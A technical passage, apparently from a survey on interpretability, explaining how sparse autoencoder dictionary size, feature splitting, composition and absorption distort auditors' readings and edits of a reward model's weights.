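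In practice, the reward function and its description are both ambiguous, and the choice of dictionary affects how the ambiguity about the reward appears. Suppose the prompt fixes the color and the model chooses the shape. Its behavior then shows that a square is worth 1 more than a circle, but doesn't constrain the values of blue and red, which are constant for a given prompt. With the single-property dictionary, an analyst can attribute all of this uncertainty to the two color latents and still report a clear preference for squares. With the combination dictionary, the uncertainty affects all four weights, and the data don't even determine whether the weight on "blue square" is positive. The preference for squares appears only as a difference between the contributions of "blue square" and "blue circle", and between those of "red square" and "red circle".

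## What changes when the dictionary grows

The two dictionaries for colored shapes were made by hand, but trained SAEs behave similarly when researchers change only the number of latents. A larger dictionary adds latents that the smaller one lacked. It also replaces broad latents with narrower ones and merges separate latents into combinations, so it doesn't contain all of the smaller dictionary's latents.

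### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023 with the example of base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one that seemed to fire on all base64. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes readable text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding the strings. The finer latents matched real differences in the network's predictions. After a single digit, for instance, the network gave a low probability to another digit, probably because the tokenizer would have merged the two.

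Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries represent those features less specifically. If so, dictionary size would matter little to an auditor, because the weight on a broad latent would summarize the weights on the ideal features it covers. But they also observed that the refinement is more complex than a tree, since latents at one size both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

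An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by merging latents. If blue and square are perpendicular unit vectors, reconstructing a blue square with two separate latents gives an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, reduces this to about $1.41\lambda$. If the penalty instead counts active latents, merging cuts it in half. But combinations take up more of the dictionary. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, separate latents need 200 entries and combinations need 10,000, so only a large dictionary has room for them.

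*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* confirmed this effect in a network with two hidden dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes data on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. A larger dictionary can therefore get a better training score because it has more directions, whether or not they mean anything.

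However, combinations are not always artifacts. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and one for "the" in mathematics. The L1 penalty may have produced them, but the network may also represent such pairs itself. A network that only added together "words that follow *the*" and "words common in physics" could not predict physics nouns as sharply as one that represented the pair separately. Bricken and colleagues thought the network probably did represent such pairs to some extent. A reward for "hedged refusals" could likewise be a single feature in the network or two features that a large dictionary has combined.

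### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test whether the latents of a larger dictionary contain new information or repackage old information. They insert a latent from a large SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information that the smaller SAE already represents. They call it a reconstruction latent, and replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE with it instead of adding it alongside them.

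"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" sorts latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, because trying every combination would take too much computation. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below a threshold with every direction in the smaller dictionary. The thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, were chosen after testing which individual latents helped. The GPT-2 Small experiments used eight dictionaries from layer 8, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The Gemma experiments used two published dictionaries from layer 12, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

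Increasing the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2 Small from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 novel latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary. Adding these to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

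The remaining latents resembled latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole, which on average reduced the number of active latents per input. In some groups, one old latent was linked to two new ones, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a single new latent was close to several old ones, as composition would predict. They could move gradually from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping groups.

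The novel latents show that part of the smaller dictionaries' error comes from information they leave out, not only from information they describe too coarsely. The squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling still removed 6%, so the results give no sign of a size at which a dictionary is complete. The exact number of novel latents is less certain, because it depends on the matching threshold and because a small dictionary offers fewer directions for a match. But the same threshold matched 94% of latents between dictionaries of equal size, so most of the 43% probably reflects the change in size.

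A concept's absence from a fitted reward is weak evidence that the reward doesn't depend on it. The 768-feature dictionary has no feature for "make sure", so an auditor using it could not find a positive weight on that phrase even if the reward depended heavily on it.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested atomicity with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. A meta-SAE learns to reconstruct each direction from a few more general directions, called meta-latents. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 Small SAE.

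The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. An earlier post, *Showing SAE latents are not atomic using meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), lists its parts with their activations: science (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and places (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20) and words starting with a capital E (0.19). A text about Einstein almost always involves a scientist, a famous person and a German name, so the sparsest solution is one latent that adds all these parts to the network's activation at once.

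Neither paper reports what share of latents decompose. The average latent uses four meta-latents, but the researchers fixed that number in advance, so a meta-SAE would use four even for directions with no real parts. A better test is whether the parts carry recognizable meaning. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. They also replaced each meta-latent with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of comparable size and retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE then performed only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore close to combinations of latents in a smaller one.

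A second meta-SAE, trained on all eight dictionaries together, shows how composition and splitting can be the same event. At 24,576 latents, one latent fires on "talk" and has a single meta-latent, for speaking. At 49,152, it splits into seven latents. Of the six whose meta-latents the post lists, one still has only the meta-latent for speaking, and the other five combine it with others, such as those for verbs used as nouns or commands at the start of a sentence. Bussmann and colleagues caution that the broad latent may look simpler partly because versions of it recur across dictionary sizes, which encourages the meta-SAE to learn a dedicated meta-latent for it.

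These experiments give good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but they don't identify atoms. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the six parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully describe it. Bussmann and colleagues don't regard the meta-latents as the true atoms either. They suspect that the meta-latents are about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

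In a reward that is linear in the activation, the weight of a compound latent is a sum over its parts. If a meta-SAE rebuilds the direction $d_i$ from meta-latent directions $m_k$ with activations $a_k$ and a remainder $r_i$, then

$$\omega_i=w^{\top}d_i=\sum_k a_k\,(w^{\top}m_k)+w^{\top}r_i$$

Suppose a latent for hedged refusals consists of hedging and refusal, each with an activation of 0.7, with no remainder. If the reward head gives +2 to hedging and −2 to refusal, the latent's weight is $1.4-1.4=0$. An auditor would correctly conclude that hedged refusals don't affect the reward, but might also wrongly conclude that hedging doesn't affect it.

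### The limit of a very wide dictionary

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, under an L1 penalty, growing dictionaries converge on something other than Bricken and colleagues' ideal set. The argument extends the blue square example to any data. If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing along their combined contribution can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With unlimited latents, some best solution therefore never uses more than one latent per input.

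Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, even at different distances. The smallest dictionary that reaches the optimum thus depends on the number of rays needed to pass through the data. It also depends on the bias and on the penalty $\lambda$, since inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

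The dictionary can stop growing once it has one latent for each direction in the data. For the cross, that is a short and sensible list. A language model's activations mix many features at varying strengths, so few of them are likely to point in the same direction, and the dictionary would approach one latent per input. Gao and colleagues warned about this outcome, which is therefore an optimum of the L1 objective. A reward fitted over such a dictionary would be a table of inputs and their scores.

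Dorrell also explains why broad latents disappear well before this limit. An optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does, unless the two point in the same direction. The hierarchy has to become a set of exclusive categories. The SAE can split "dog" into breeds, or it can keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors, which is called absorption. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents and found none that broke the rule behind this result. The same SAE did violate the rule on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the separation into exclusive categories fits the training text rather than language in general.

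The theory covers only an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder, and real dictionaries have far fewer latents than training inputs. It shows which direction the objective pushes a dictionary, but not how far a dictionary of 65,536 latents has gone.

### Features with more than one dimension

So far we have treated each feature as a single direction that is present or absent, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A latent has only one decoder direction, so it can represent only one place on the circle well.

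Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how many latents this requires. Suppose a feature has $d$ dimensions and takes values at a distance $t$ from the origin in every direction, and the SAE must rebuild each value to within an error $\varepsilon$. If at most $k$ latents may be active for this feature at once, and $k$ is less than $d$, the number of latents $N$ satisfies

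$$N\ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent and an allowed error of a tenth of the radius, each latent covers about 5.7 degrees on either side of its direction, so the whole circle takes 32 latents. Each extra dimension multiplies the order of magnitude by another factor of ten.

If $d$ latents may fire together, $d$ perpendicular directions are enough to rebuild every value of a $d$-dimensional feature exactly. However, the second part of the proof shows that the L1 penalty makes this compact solution unstable. The penalty shrinks every active latent by $\lambda$, so when all $d$ perpendicular latents are active, the errors add up to a vector of length $\lambda\sqrt d$. A new latent pointing between the existing ones can lower the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the penalty, so adding it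 lowers the total loss. The same argument then applies to other gaps between latents. Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that the process ends only when the latents cover the feature at a spacing of about $\lambda/t$, which takes a number of latents proportional to $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$.

The proof concerns the L1 penalty, but the accompanying experiments show a similar result for other designs. The experiments used five common types of SAE, including TopK and JumpReLU, each with 256 latents and trained on a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space. All five spread a single shape over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel latents.

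This kind of splitting can also make a dictionary less complete. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If extra latents on a common multidimensional feature keep reducing the loss, the SAE may keep assigning latents to it and never reach rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. However, when the simulated features also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents early, and Michaud and colleagues could not tell which case better describes real networks.

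Multidimensional splitting turns one fact about a reward into many. Suppose a reward head's slope within the weekday plane points toward Saturday. With 32 latents around the circle, the weights fall gradually from a maximum near Saturday, through zero, to a minimum on the opposite side. The auditor's list then has 32 entries, about half of them negative, to describe one vector in the plane.

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is an SAE whose units are whole subspaces. They prove that, for a single feature of this kind, the best solution uses one unit that recovers the subspace. Only the unit's position in the list and the choice of axes within the subspace remain arbitrary. The slope of the reward within the plane doesn't depend on the axes, so two such SAEs that both recovered the plane would give the same slope. Of the descriptions considered so far, this comes closest to a canonical one, but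 only if the feature fills a subspace and the analyst allows each unit enough dimensions.

### Redundancy among the strongest latents

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* turned the idea of atomic units into measurements. Its ideal is a one-to-one match between concepts and latents, which gives four criteria: no redundant latents, no missing concepts, no latents with several meanings and no unused latents. A fifth, that few latents are active at once, keeps explanations short enough to read. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts cannot meet the first four because some concepts must go missing or share a latent, and one with more cannot because some latents must be unused or redundant.

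Researchers evaluated more than 600 SAEs and paid special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation. To test whether a latent has a single meaning, they gave a language model the latent's description and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly each activated the latent. The ranking was fully correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it.

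Redundancy showed a clearer pattern, with the dominant quarter having 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average active latent. Two latents counted as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In one SAE for the Pythia-160M model, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the network's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way. Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for latents that fire in different contexts but have nearly the same effect.

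Dominant latents are likely to contribute a lot to a reward, so they will probably appear near the top of an auditor's list. If one is a shard, its label describes the context in which it fires, but the reward may depend on the effect it shares with other shards. The auditor could then report a reward for hedging in formal letters when the network rewards hedging in general. Checking for parallel decoder directions would reveal many such cases, although two latents with a similarity of 0.74 can still have different weights.

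### What splitting does to a fitted weight

When the weights come from a fit to data, splitting can change the reward as well as its description. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, shows this in a few lines. Suppose a "hedging" latent fires with an activation of 1 on 100 responses, and hedging truly adds 1 to the score of each. With a penalty $\rho$ on the squared weight, the estimate from $n$ responses is

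$$\hat\omega=\arg\min_{\omega}\left[\,n(1-\omega)^2+\rho\,\omega^2\right]=\frac{n}{n+\rho}$$

With $\rho=10$, the estimated weight is $100/110\approx0.91$. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces "hedging" with ten latents for ten kinds of hedging, exactly one of which fires on each hedged response. Each latent fires on only ten responses, so each weight is $10/20=0.50$. The data and the true reward are the same, but the fitted reward for a hedged response has fallen from 0.91 to 0.50.

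The ridge regression penalty acts as a prior that each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero. With one latent, the analyst assumes that all hedging has the same value. With ten, the analyst assumes that the ten values are unrelated, so it would be surprising for all of them to be high. The average of ten independent weights has a tenth of the variance of one weight, which has the same effect as a penalty ten times as large: $100/(100+100)=0.50$. A larger dictionary therefore strengthens the prior without anyone choosing to do so.

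Uneven splitting can create differences that don't exist in the network. If the 100 responses divide into 90 with medical hedging and 10 with legal hedging, the weights are 0.90 and 0.50. The auditor would report that medical hedging raises the reward almost twice as much as legal hedging, although the true effects are equal. A penalty on absolute weights, which many analysts prefer because it gives shorter lists, can remove hedging from the report entirely. With $\rho=10$, the weight is 0.95 for a single latent, 0.50 for each of ten, and zero for each of twenty.

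A dictionary that contained both the broad latent and its ten children would largely avoid the problem. Ridge regression would give 0.83 to "hedging" and 0.08 to each child, for a total of 0.92. But according to Dorrell, an optimal L1 dictionary cannot keep this kind of hierarchy.

More data also weakens the effect. With 10,000 hedged responses, the estimates are 0.999 for one latent and 0.99 for ten. How much data an auditor needs depends on how often each latent fires. SARM, the reward model with a built-in dictionary, learned from 80,000 pairs of responses, with 192 of its 65,536 latents active at a time. If activity were spread evenly, each latent would fire on about 470 responses. Activity is usually very uneven, so many latents would fire on far fewer, and a penalty on the weights would affect those latents most.

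Computing the weights from the reward head as $w^{\top}d_i$ avoids this prior because it involves no penalty. The weights can still be diluted when several narrow latents fire together and each supplies part of one concept's vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same effect for attention, where a latent that carries a fraction of a vector gets a correspondingly smaller score. The paper offers this as one possible reason why a smaller share of latents passed its test in a Llama dictionary of 32,768 latents than in a Gemma dictionary of 16,384.

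### Size as a choice of resolution

Many researchers respond that no single size has to be correct. Bussmann and colleagues compare dictionaries to levels of description in science, where cells and organisms are useful in different contexts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that outline structures in medical images, follows this approach by comparing dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. The smallest had broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had fragmented latents and many that never fired, so the paper uses the 16-times dictionary.

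Choosing the dictionary size to suit the task works well when the task supplies a way to tell which size is better, but a claim about a network's goal often doesn't supply one. SARM's benchmark score barely changed across five dictionary sizes, so accuracy can't determine which to use. An auditor could choose the most readable size, but then the number of parts in the reported goal would depend on what the auditor finds easy to read. Similarly, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines an ideal number of latents only once someone has fixed the set of concepts and how fine they should be.

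The comparison with levels of description also assumes that the levels fit together, as a city map fits inside a country map. Dictionaries would fit together this way if each broad latent were the sum of its narrower ones, so that an auditor could add up the narrower latents' contributions to get the broad latent's. This often works when a latent simply splits, but not when latents merge, since a "hedged refusal" latent belongs partly to "hedging" and partly to "refusal".

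A coarse dictionary can lose detail, and it can also describe the reward incorrectly. In the earlier example of three colors and three shapes, suppose the reward is 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else. The dictionary of nine combinations expresses this exactly. The dictionary of six single properties can only add a value for the color to a value for the shape. If all nine inputs are equally common, its best fit gives 0.56 to a blue square, 0.22 to other blue shapes and other squares, and −0.11 to the rest. In this fit, changing a red circle to blue raises the reward by a third of a point, but in the network the reward stays at 0.

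If a network rewards hedging only in medical answers, and these make up a tenth of the hedged responses, a broad hedging latent would get a weight of about 0.1, which looks like a weak, general preference. A finer dictionary with a separate latent for medical hedging could reveal that the preference is strong and narrow. The two dictionaries would give different predictions about whether the network rewards hedging in legal advice, so they can't both provide acceptable summaries of its goal. The broad latent's weight would also rise if medical questions made up more of the data.

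*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under certain conditions, data built from a sparse dictionary have only one efficient description. Any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly needs at least twice the description length. If a network's activations met those conditions, one dictionary size would be right regardless of the auditor's task.

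Without such a guarantee, the resolution reply supports claims that specify the dictionary's size, such as "in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, hedging has a weight of 0.9", but not the claim that hedging is one of the network's goals and medical hedging is not. The auditor can settle the practical part of that question by adding hedges to medical and legal answers and comparing the network's scores before and after. If the scores rise only for the medical answers, the preference is narrow, even if the auditor's dictionary has just one latent for hedging.

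## Latents that fail to fire where their label applies

A latent that doesn't fire adds nothing to a response's score, however large its weight, and its label doesn't show which texts it missed. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a systematic pattern in these omissions and called it feature absorption. A specific latent, such as the one for "short", fires in place of a general one, such as the one for words that start with S. The specific latent's decoder direction includes the general concept's direction as well as its own.

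When a concept splits in the ordinary way, an auditor can see from the labels that narrower latents divide it. For example, one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the general latent keeps a label that is right almost everywhere, but in the missing cases other latents fire instead, and their labels don't mention the concept. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, traced an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead.

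Some later work uses "absorption" in almost the opposite sense. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term when a single latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Here it always means that a general latent fails to fire in some cases where its label applies.

### The first-letter test

To show that a latent missed a case, a researcher has to know that the concept applies to the text and that the network represents it there. Both are debatable for a concept like hedging, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and asked for the first letter of a new word. The model did this well. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the activation at the word's position, using 80% of the words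 for training and the rest for testing. If the probe succeeds on a word, the activation contains the information, and a latent for that letter that doesn't fire has missed it.

They applied the test to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE's latents performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with few active latents per input, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. In SAEs with many active latents, they fired on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

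In one of these SAEs, at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085, the model became much less likely to answer S, but removing only the part of the latent outside the probe's direction had almost no effect.

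Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement with four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. This is usually one latent, and they add another only if it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on the latents by more than 0.03. A letter divided between uppercase and lowercase latents therefore counts as split and not as absorbed.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
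3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0, measured in logits (the model's raw output scores).

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

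Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and others that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with L1 and TopK designs. The rate rose with the size of the dictionary and fell as more latents were allowed to be active. It varied widely between letters but followed no clear pattern across layers. Using SAEBench's version of the metric, Bussmann and colleagues found a rate of 0.49 in an SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average, meaning that the letter latents missed about half the words that the probe recognized.

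The original metric probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count words on which the main latent fires weakly or words for which absorption is split between two specific latents. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, although they argue that a range of values would work about as well. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and removing a latent at the original word no longer affects the answer.

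SAEBench avoids this last problem, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of removing it. If $q$ is that direction, latent $i$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_i(h)\,(d_i^{\top}q)}{h^{\top}q}$$

of the concept in activation $h$. This version is better suited to a reward, since it needs no question with a one-word answer. An auditor with enough labeled examples of hedged and unhedged answers could train a probe for hedging and calculate which latents carry it in each response.

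### Why absorption lowers the training loss

A small example shows that the training objective favors absorption. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Of 100 inputs, 90 have the activation $p$ and 10 have the activation $p+c$. The general feature $p$ could represent hedging, and $c$ whatever distinguishes medical hedging from other hedging, so $c$ never occurs without $p$.

A "separate" dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$. An "absorbed" dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, which fires alone on the 10 medical inputs with an activation of $\sqrt2$. Both rebuild every activation perfectly, but they differ in sparsity:

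| | Separate dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on $p+c$ | 2 | 1 |
| Average number active | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 norm | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The absorbed dictionary has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but its limit on active latents also favors the absorbed dictionary. If only one latent may fire, the separate dictionary must drop either $p$ or $c$ from the 10 medical inputs, while the absorbed dictionary keeps both.

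An ordinary encoder can produce the gap. If the general latent's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with $p-c$, the result is 1 on $p$ and $1-1=0$ on $p+c$. The latent's decoder direction is still $p$, which is correct, so the gap is in the encoder.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move smoothly from separate latents to absorbed ones. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The general latent has the encoder direction $p-\delta c$ and the decoder direction $p$, and the specific latent has the encoder direction $c$ and the decoder direction $c+\delta p$. On $p+c$ their activations are $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the reconstruction is

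$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c$$

for every $\delta$. The error stays at zero while the average L1 norm in the example falls from 1.1 to $1.1-0.1\delta$. So every small step toward absorption reduces the loss. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than one. Rescaling it to length one gives an average norm of $0.9+0.1\,(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2})$, which also falls at every step, ending at the 1.04 in the table.

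This explains the effect of dictionary size, because a latent for "short" can absorb the letter S only if the dictionary is large enough to include that latent. It also explains why stronger sparsity makes absorption worse.

Absorption can occur even when the features form an imperfect hierarchy. In simulations with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one. When the general feature accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 on a typical input with both features and didn't fire when the general feature was weaker. They call this partial absorption. In a fitted reward, it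 would make the general concept's contribution look smaller on the inputs where a specific latent is also active.

The example also fits the rule behind Dorrell's "dog" and "labrador" result, that no optimal latent fires only when another is active. The latent for $c$ in the separate dictionary violates this rule, while the absorbed dictionary satisfies it because its two latents never fire together. The label "hedging" should therefore be "hedging, except in medical answers", with further exceptions for any other kind of hedging that has its own latent.

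The exceptions to a latent's label depend on the SAE's training text, so an auditor who trains an SAE on web pages and applies it to chat responses can't assume that the exceptions are the same in both.

### Editing a reward through an absorbed dictionary

Let the reward head be $w=p$, so that the network rewards hedging equally whether or not it is medical. All 100 inputs score 1. In the separate dictionary, the hedging latent has weight 1 and the medical latent has weight 0, which describes the reward accurately. In the absorbed dictionary, the hedging latent has weight 1 and the medical hedging latent has weight $w^{\top}(p+c)/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. An auditor would report that the network rewards two things, although it rewards only hedging.

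The difference becomes practical when someone edits the reward by setting a latent's weight to zero:

| Edit | Score on the 90 other hedges | Score on the 10 medical hedges |
|---|---|---|
| None, either dictionary | 1 | 1 |
| Separate dictionary, hedging weight set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed dictionary, hedging weight set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate dictionary, medical weight set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbed dictionary, medical weight set to 0 | 1 | 0 |

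In the absorbed dictionary, an edit meant to remove the reward for hedging leaves it fully in place for medical answers. The average score falls by 90%, so the edit would appear mostly successful in a test that measured only the average. A language model trained on the edited reward would still be rewarded for hedging about medicine. An edit meant to remove a special preference for medical hedging would instead make medical answers the only ones in which hedging gets no reward.

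Changing a single weight in SARM risks this error. Beigi and colleagues' method in IR³ is less at risk because it penalizes a group of latents, but only if the group includes the absorbing ones. In the earlier example, a latent fires on 5% of ordinary responses and 60% of hacked ones, and scores 2.5 against a threshold of 2. If a more specific latent absorbs a tenth of the cases in each set, the general latent still scores about 2.4. The specific latent fires on 0.5% of ordinary responses and 6% of hacked ones, so it scores about 0.8 and the method doesn't flag it. The penalty then misses that tenth of the hacked cases.

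Sorting the latents by weight wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. If a reward head pointed along the "starts with S" probe, latent 1085 would have about a fifth of latent 6510's weight and appear far down the list, but on "short" it would contribute about as much as latent 6510 does elsewhere. The auditor has to check contributions on individual responses, especially those where the concept is clearly present but its latent doesn't fire.

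An edit to the reward head itself avoids the gap. Subtracting the part of $w$ that lies along the general latent's decoder direction gives

$$w'=w-(w^{\top}p)\,p=0$$

and lowers the score to 0 on all 100 inputs, even in the absorbed dictionary. This works because absorption leaves that decoder direction intact. In a real network the directions of different features overlap, so the same edit would also change the reward for other things to some extent, and it relies on the decoder direction being accurate.

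### Partial remedies

Absorption needs the general latent's encoder and decoder to point in different directions, so one remedy is to tie the SAE's weights, which makes the two directions the same. In simulations with as many latents as features, tied SAEs recovered the true features where ordinary ones showed absorption. *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had similar problems, and traces them to dictionaries with too few latents. In a simulation with 20 features and only 5 latents, two specific features each occurred alongside a general feature that had no latent of its own. The tied SAE mixed part of the general feature into both of their latents. An extra penalty on weak activations fixed this in the simulation, but the researchers couldn't get it to work well on real language models.

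Matryoshka SAEs change the objective instead. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss is the sum of the errors at every size. If the latent for "short" comes late in the list, it can't reduce the error of the first 2,048, so the latent for the letter S has to fire on "short" to keep that error low. In the example with $p$ and $c$, a first group containing only the latent for $p$ has an average squared error of 0.10 if the latent fires on everything, and 0.20 if it doesn't fire on the medical inputs.

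With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It needed only one latent per letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

But a small first group creates a different distortion, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. (The name has nothing to do with hedged answers.) When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent. Dorrell's theory gives the same result for hierarchies, where an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent and none for labradors has to mix the labrador direction into "dog". In the running example, the best single latent is tilted about 6 degrees from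 $p$ toward $c$, which lowers the average error from 0.10 to 0.089. If the reward head were $w=c$, so that only the medical part added to the score, this general latent would contribute about 0.11 to the score of a non-medical hedge, even though the network itself would give that hedge zero.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, while this kind of mixing gets worse as they shrink. To measure mixing, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, a range that includes the first group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Giving the nested groups different importance in the loss can improve the balance, but both problems remain. Anyone describing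 a reward with these SAEs therefore has to choose between general latents that miss some cases and general latents whose directions, and therefore weights, include a little of something else.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep only the latents that repeatedly prove useful. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest group by how strongly each affects the language model's next-token prediction. They then select the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect and start again, carrying over only that set's encoder directions. After seven rounds of 500 million tokens each, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around these 197 had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, automated interpretability scores fell sharply when few latents could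 be active, and finding the 197 took seven full training runs.

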